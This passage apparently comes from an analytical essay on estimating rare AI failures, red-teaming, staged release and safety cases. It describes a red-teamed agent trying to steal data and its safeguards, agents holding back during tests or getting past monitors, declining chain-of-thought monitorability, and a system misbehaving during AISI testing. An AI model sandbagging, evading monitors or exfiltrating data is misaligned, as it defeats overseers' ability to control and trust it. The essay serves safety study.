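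Their method relies on a regular pattern in the highest values. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a 10⁻⁶ chance of producing the bad output, and the riskiest of 1,000 prompts has a 10⁻³ chance. The exponent has halved, from 6 to 3, while the number of prompts has gone up tenfold. The method assumes that this continues:

| Prompts | Chance of a bad output from the riskiest prompt |
|---|---|
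| 100 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 1,000 | 10⁻³ |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 10⁻¹·⁵ ≈ 3% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 10⁻⁰·⁷⁵ ≈ 18% |

Jones and colleagues fitted the trend to the ten highest values in the test set. They tested the method on several Claude models with prompts that asked for dangerous information. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, the figure was 72%. The average error was a factor of about 50, because some forecasts were very far off. About a third of the forecasts were too low.

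This is useful for deciding whether a model needs more work before release, but a factor of ten is a wide margin for a guarantee. They also forecast only for sets up to 1,000 times the size of the test set, while popular models receive billions of prompts a day. And they assumed that the prompts in use would be of the same kinds as those in the tests.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows how the forecast can go wrong even when the test prompts and the real prompts come from the same source. If one prompt in 10,000 is especially risky, a test set of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none, but a million real prompts will contain about 100. Extending the trend from a test set with no such prompts can't predict the worst cases. When Schwarzer and Niekum applied the method to real prompts marked as toxic, it underestimated the worst case for all eleven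 models they tested.

Instead of changing the forecast, they trained the model so that its riskiest responses followed the trend. This reduced the squared error of the forecasts by a factor of about 60 in a game where the model had to keep a password secret. The training also lowered the worst-case risk. This approach resembles training a network so that a verifier can prove things about it. But the developer needs a large training set that includes the rare kinds of prompt, so the method doesn't help with dangers that nobody has sampled.

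Other researchers try to observe rare failures with fewer samples. Suppose one answer in 1,000 starts in a worrying way, and one in 1,000 of those goes on to become a real failure. A tester sampling whole answers would need about a million to see one failure. The tester could instead sample 10,000 answers, keep the ten or so worrying beginnings and have the model continue each one 1,000 times. That takes about 20,000 samples and should produce around ten failures. Each of these counts for only a thousandth of a failure, because the tester made 1,000 continuations of each beginning, so the estimate is

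10 × (1/1,000) / 10,000 = 1 in a million

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) presents a version of this that uses the model's internal activations to judge which beginnings of answers look risky. This version still requires running the model, unlike ARC's estimates, which avoid sampling. It works less well if an answer looks harmless until its last few words.

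### Looking for failures on purpose

In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, people or other AI systems look for inputs that make a model fail. They can find inputs that random tests would almost certainly miss, such as the one 20-letter string that opened the faulty login program. But if they find nothing, the 3/n limit doesn't apply, because they didn't choose their inputs at random from real use.

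Safeguard tests are better evidence of how much effort an attack takes than of whether a system is secure. AISI's testers have found a way around the safeguards of every system they tested, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The time they needed to find a general method rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, about a 40-fold increase. That is progress, but a team that gave up after an hour would have reported that the newer model was secure.

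Tests that provoke serious failures can also be dangerous themselves. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) mentions a recent case in which an AI system misbehaved during the institute's own testing.

### Releasing a model in stages

Developers can also let a few people use a model before they release it to everyone. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes different safeguards for three stages: research in isolated environments, use inside the company and release to the public. A staged release gives developers evidence from real tasks, which partly avoids the problem of unrealistic tests.

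The zero-failure limit shows how much risk remains at each stage. Suppose the first n uses go well and the developer then allows ten times as many. The number of failures in the next stage could be as high as

(3/n) × 10n = 30

This is the same whether n is 1,000 or a billion. A more cautious developer who allowed only another n uses would face up to 3 failures. Small stages therefore limit how many failures happen before somebody can respond, but they don't make it likely that none will happen.

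This is a sensible way to deal with rude answers or faulty code, because users notice them and the developer can withdraw the model. It is much less useful against a failure that takes months to detect, or one that becomes more likely once the model has wider access. The first users may also differ from later ones.

### What goes into a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use, with evidence for each step. Regulators and companies use safety cases in aviation and nuclear power. The argument has to start with an exact claim because no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions, as the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) put it. For example, "The model is safe" is too vague to argue about, but "This model, used only by our own programmers, will not send confidential data outside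 the company" is specific enough.

In January 2025, Tomek Korbak and colleagues at AISI and the AI safety group Redwood Research published a sketch of a safety case for almost exactly that claim. It deals with a hypothetical AI agent working inside an AI company. It doesn't try to show that the agent is aligned. Instead, it argues that the agent couldn't steal data even if it tried. A red team builds a version of the agent that does try, in a setting like the real one, and measures how often the safeguards stop it. The argument then needs three premises:

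1. The red team has brought out the agent's full ability to steal data.
2. The safeguards work at least as well in real use as they did in the test.
3. The developers have been cautious in extrapolating from the test to real use.

If the red team's agent makes 1,000 varied attempts and the safeguards stop them all, the zero-failure limit implies that fewer than about 0.3% of similar attempts would succeed. If the company shuts down a deployed agent the first time it is caught, the chance that the agent ever succeeds is also below about 0.3%, because its first attempt either works or gets it shut down. Ordinary tests can't set such a limit for a hostile agent, because they measure only what the agent does during the test, when it could simply behave well.

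The first premise is the weakest. The red team can show that an attack exists by finding it, but failing to find a better one doesn't show that none exists. The agent might hold back during the test, or think of something that its human opponents didn't. This is more likely if the agent is more capable than they are, which is also when the company would most need the safety case.

The companies' own safety cases are at an early stage. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that no frontier training run with reinforcement learning should continue without a structured safety document. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, Bu Shuqing explains how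 the company's guidelines would work. The document must cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. A colleague then looks for holes in the argument and writes a dissent, and any senior leader reviewing the document can veto the run. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, training stops automatically.

Three layers of protection help most when they fail independently, as with an aircraft's hydraulic pumps. But a model that is good at working out how people are watching it might use that skill to get past both its tests and its monitor. Butler and Finelli made a similar objection to running several separately written versions of a program, since nobody could show that the versions would fail independently.

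Monitoring may also get harder. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) calls the ability to monitor models a "core pillar" of the company's safety cases, but its experiments indicate that more capable models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. A safety case that was sound for one model may therefore fail for the next, even if the company follows the same procedure.

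### Is a reasoned case good enough?

Supporters of safety cases can point out that most engineering has no stronger assurance. The aviation software standard doesn't produce a failure rate, and bridge codes rest partly on past practice. On this view, demanding a mathematical proof from AI developers would be unreasonable when aircraft makers rely on tests, safety margins, monitoring and argument.

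But aircraft makers have decades of flights to show whether their arguments were right. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies don't make standardised safety claims that outsiders can cleanly check. A company can complete a safety case and still have little idea how often cases of that quality are wrong.

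Long (2026) argues in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that the usual safety engineering methods run into unsolved scientific problems as soon as anyone applies them to advanced AI. Safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary between the system and its environment and stating the conditions in which the system will operate. This is fairly easy for a pump but much harder for an agent that writes new programs, hires people online and gives instructions to other agents, because those programs, people and agents could all count as part of the system.

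A more basic objection applies when a single error can't be undone. Yudkowsky's argument about having only one attempt is as much an objection to safety cases as to trial and error. Suppose each safety case for a new model is right 99% of the time. That would be excellent for products that a company can recall. But if each mistake would be an irreversible disaster, the chance of at least one disaster over 50 models would be

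1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

Nuclear safety cases are only a partial precedent for AI. Engineers write them even though an accident can do lasting damage, but they know the physics of the reactor and can estimate the worst accident from the amount of fuel inside it. Nobody can make a comparable estimate for a very capable AI system with wide access to the internet. Developers can limit the worst-case damage by restricting what the system can reach, and those restrictions are easier to check than the system's intentions. But they also make the system less useful, so a company has a commercial reason to loosen them each time a release goes well.
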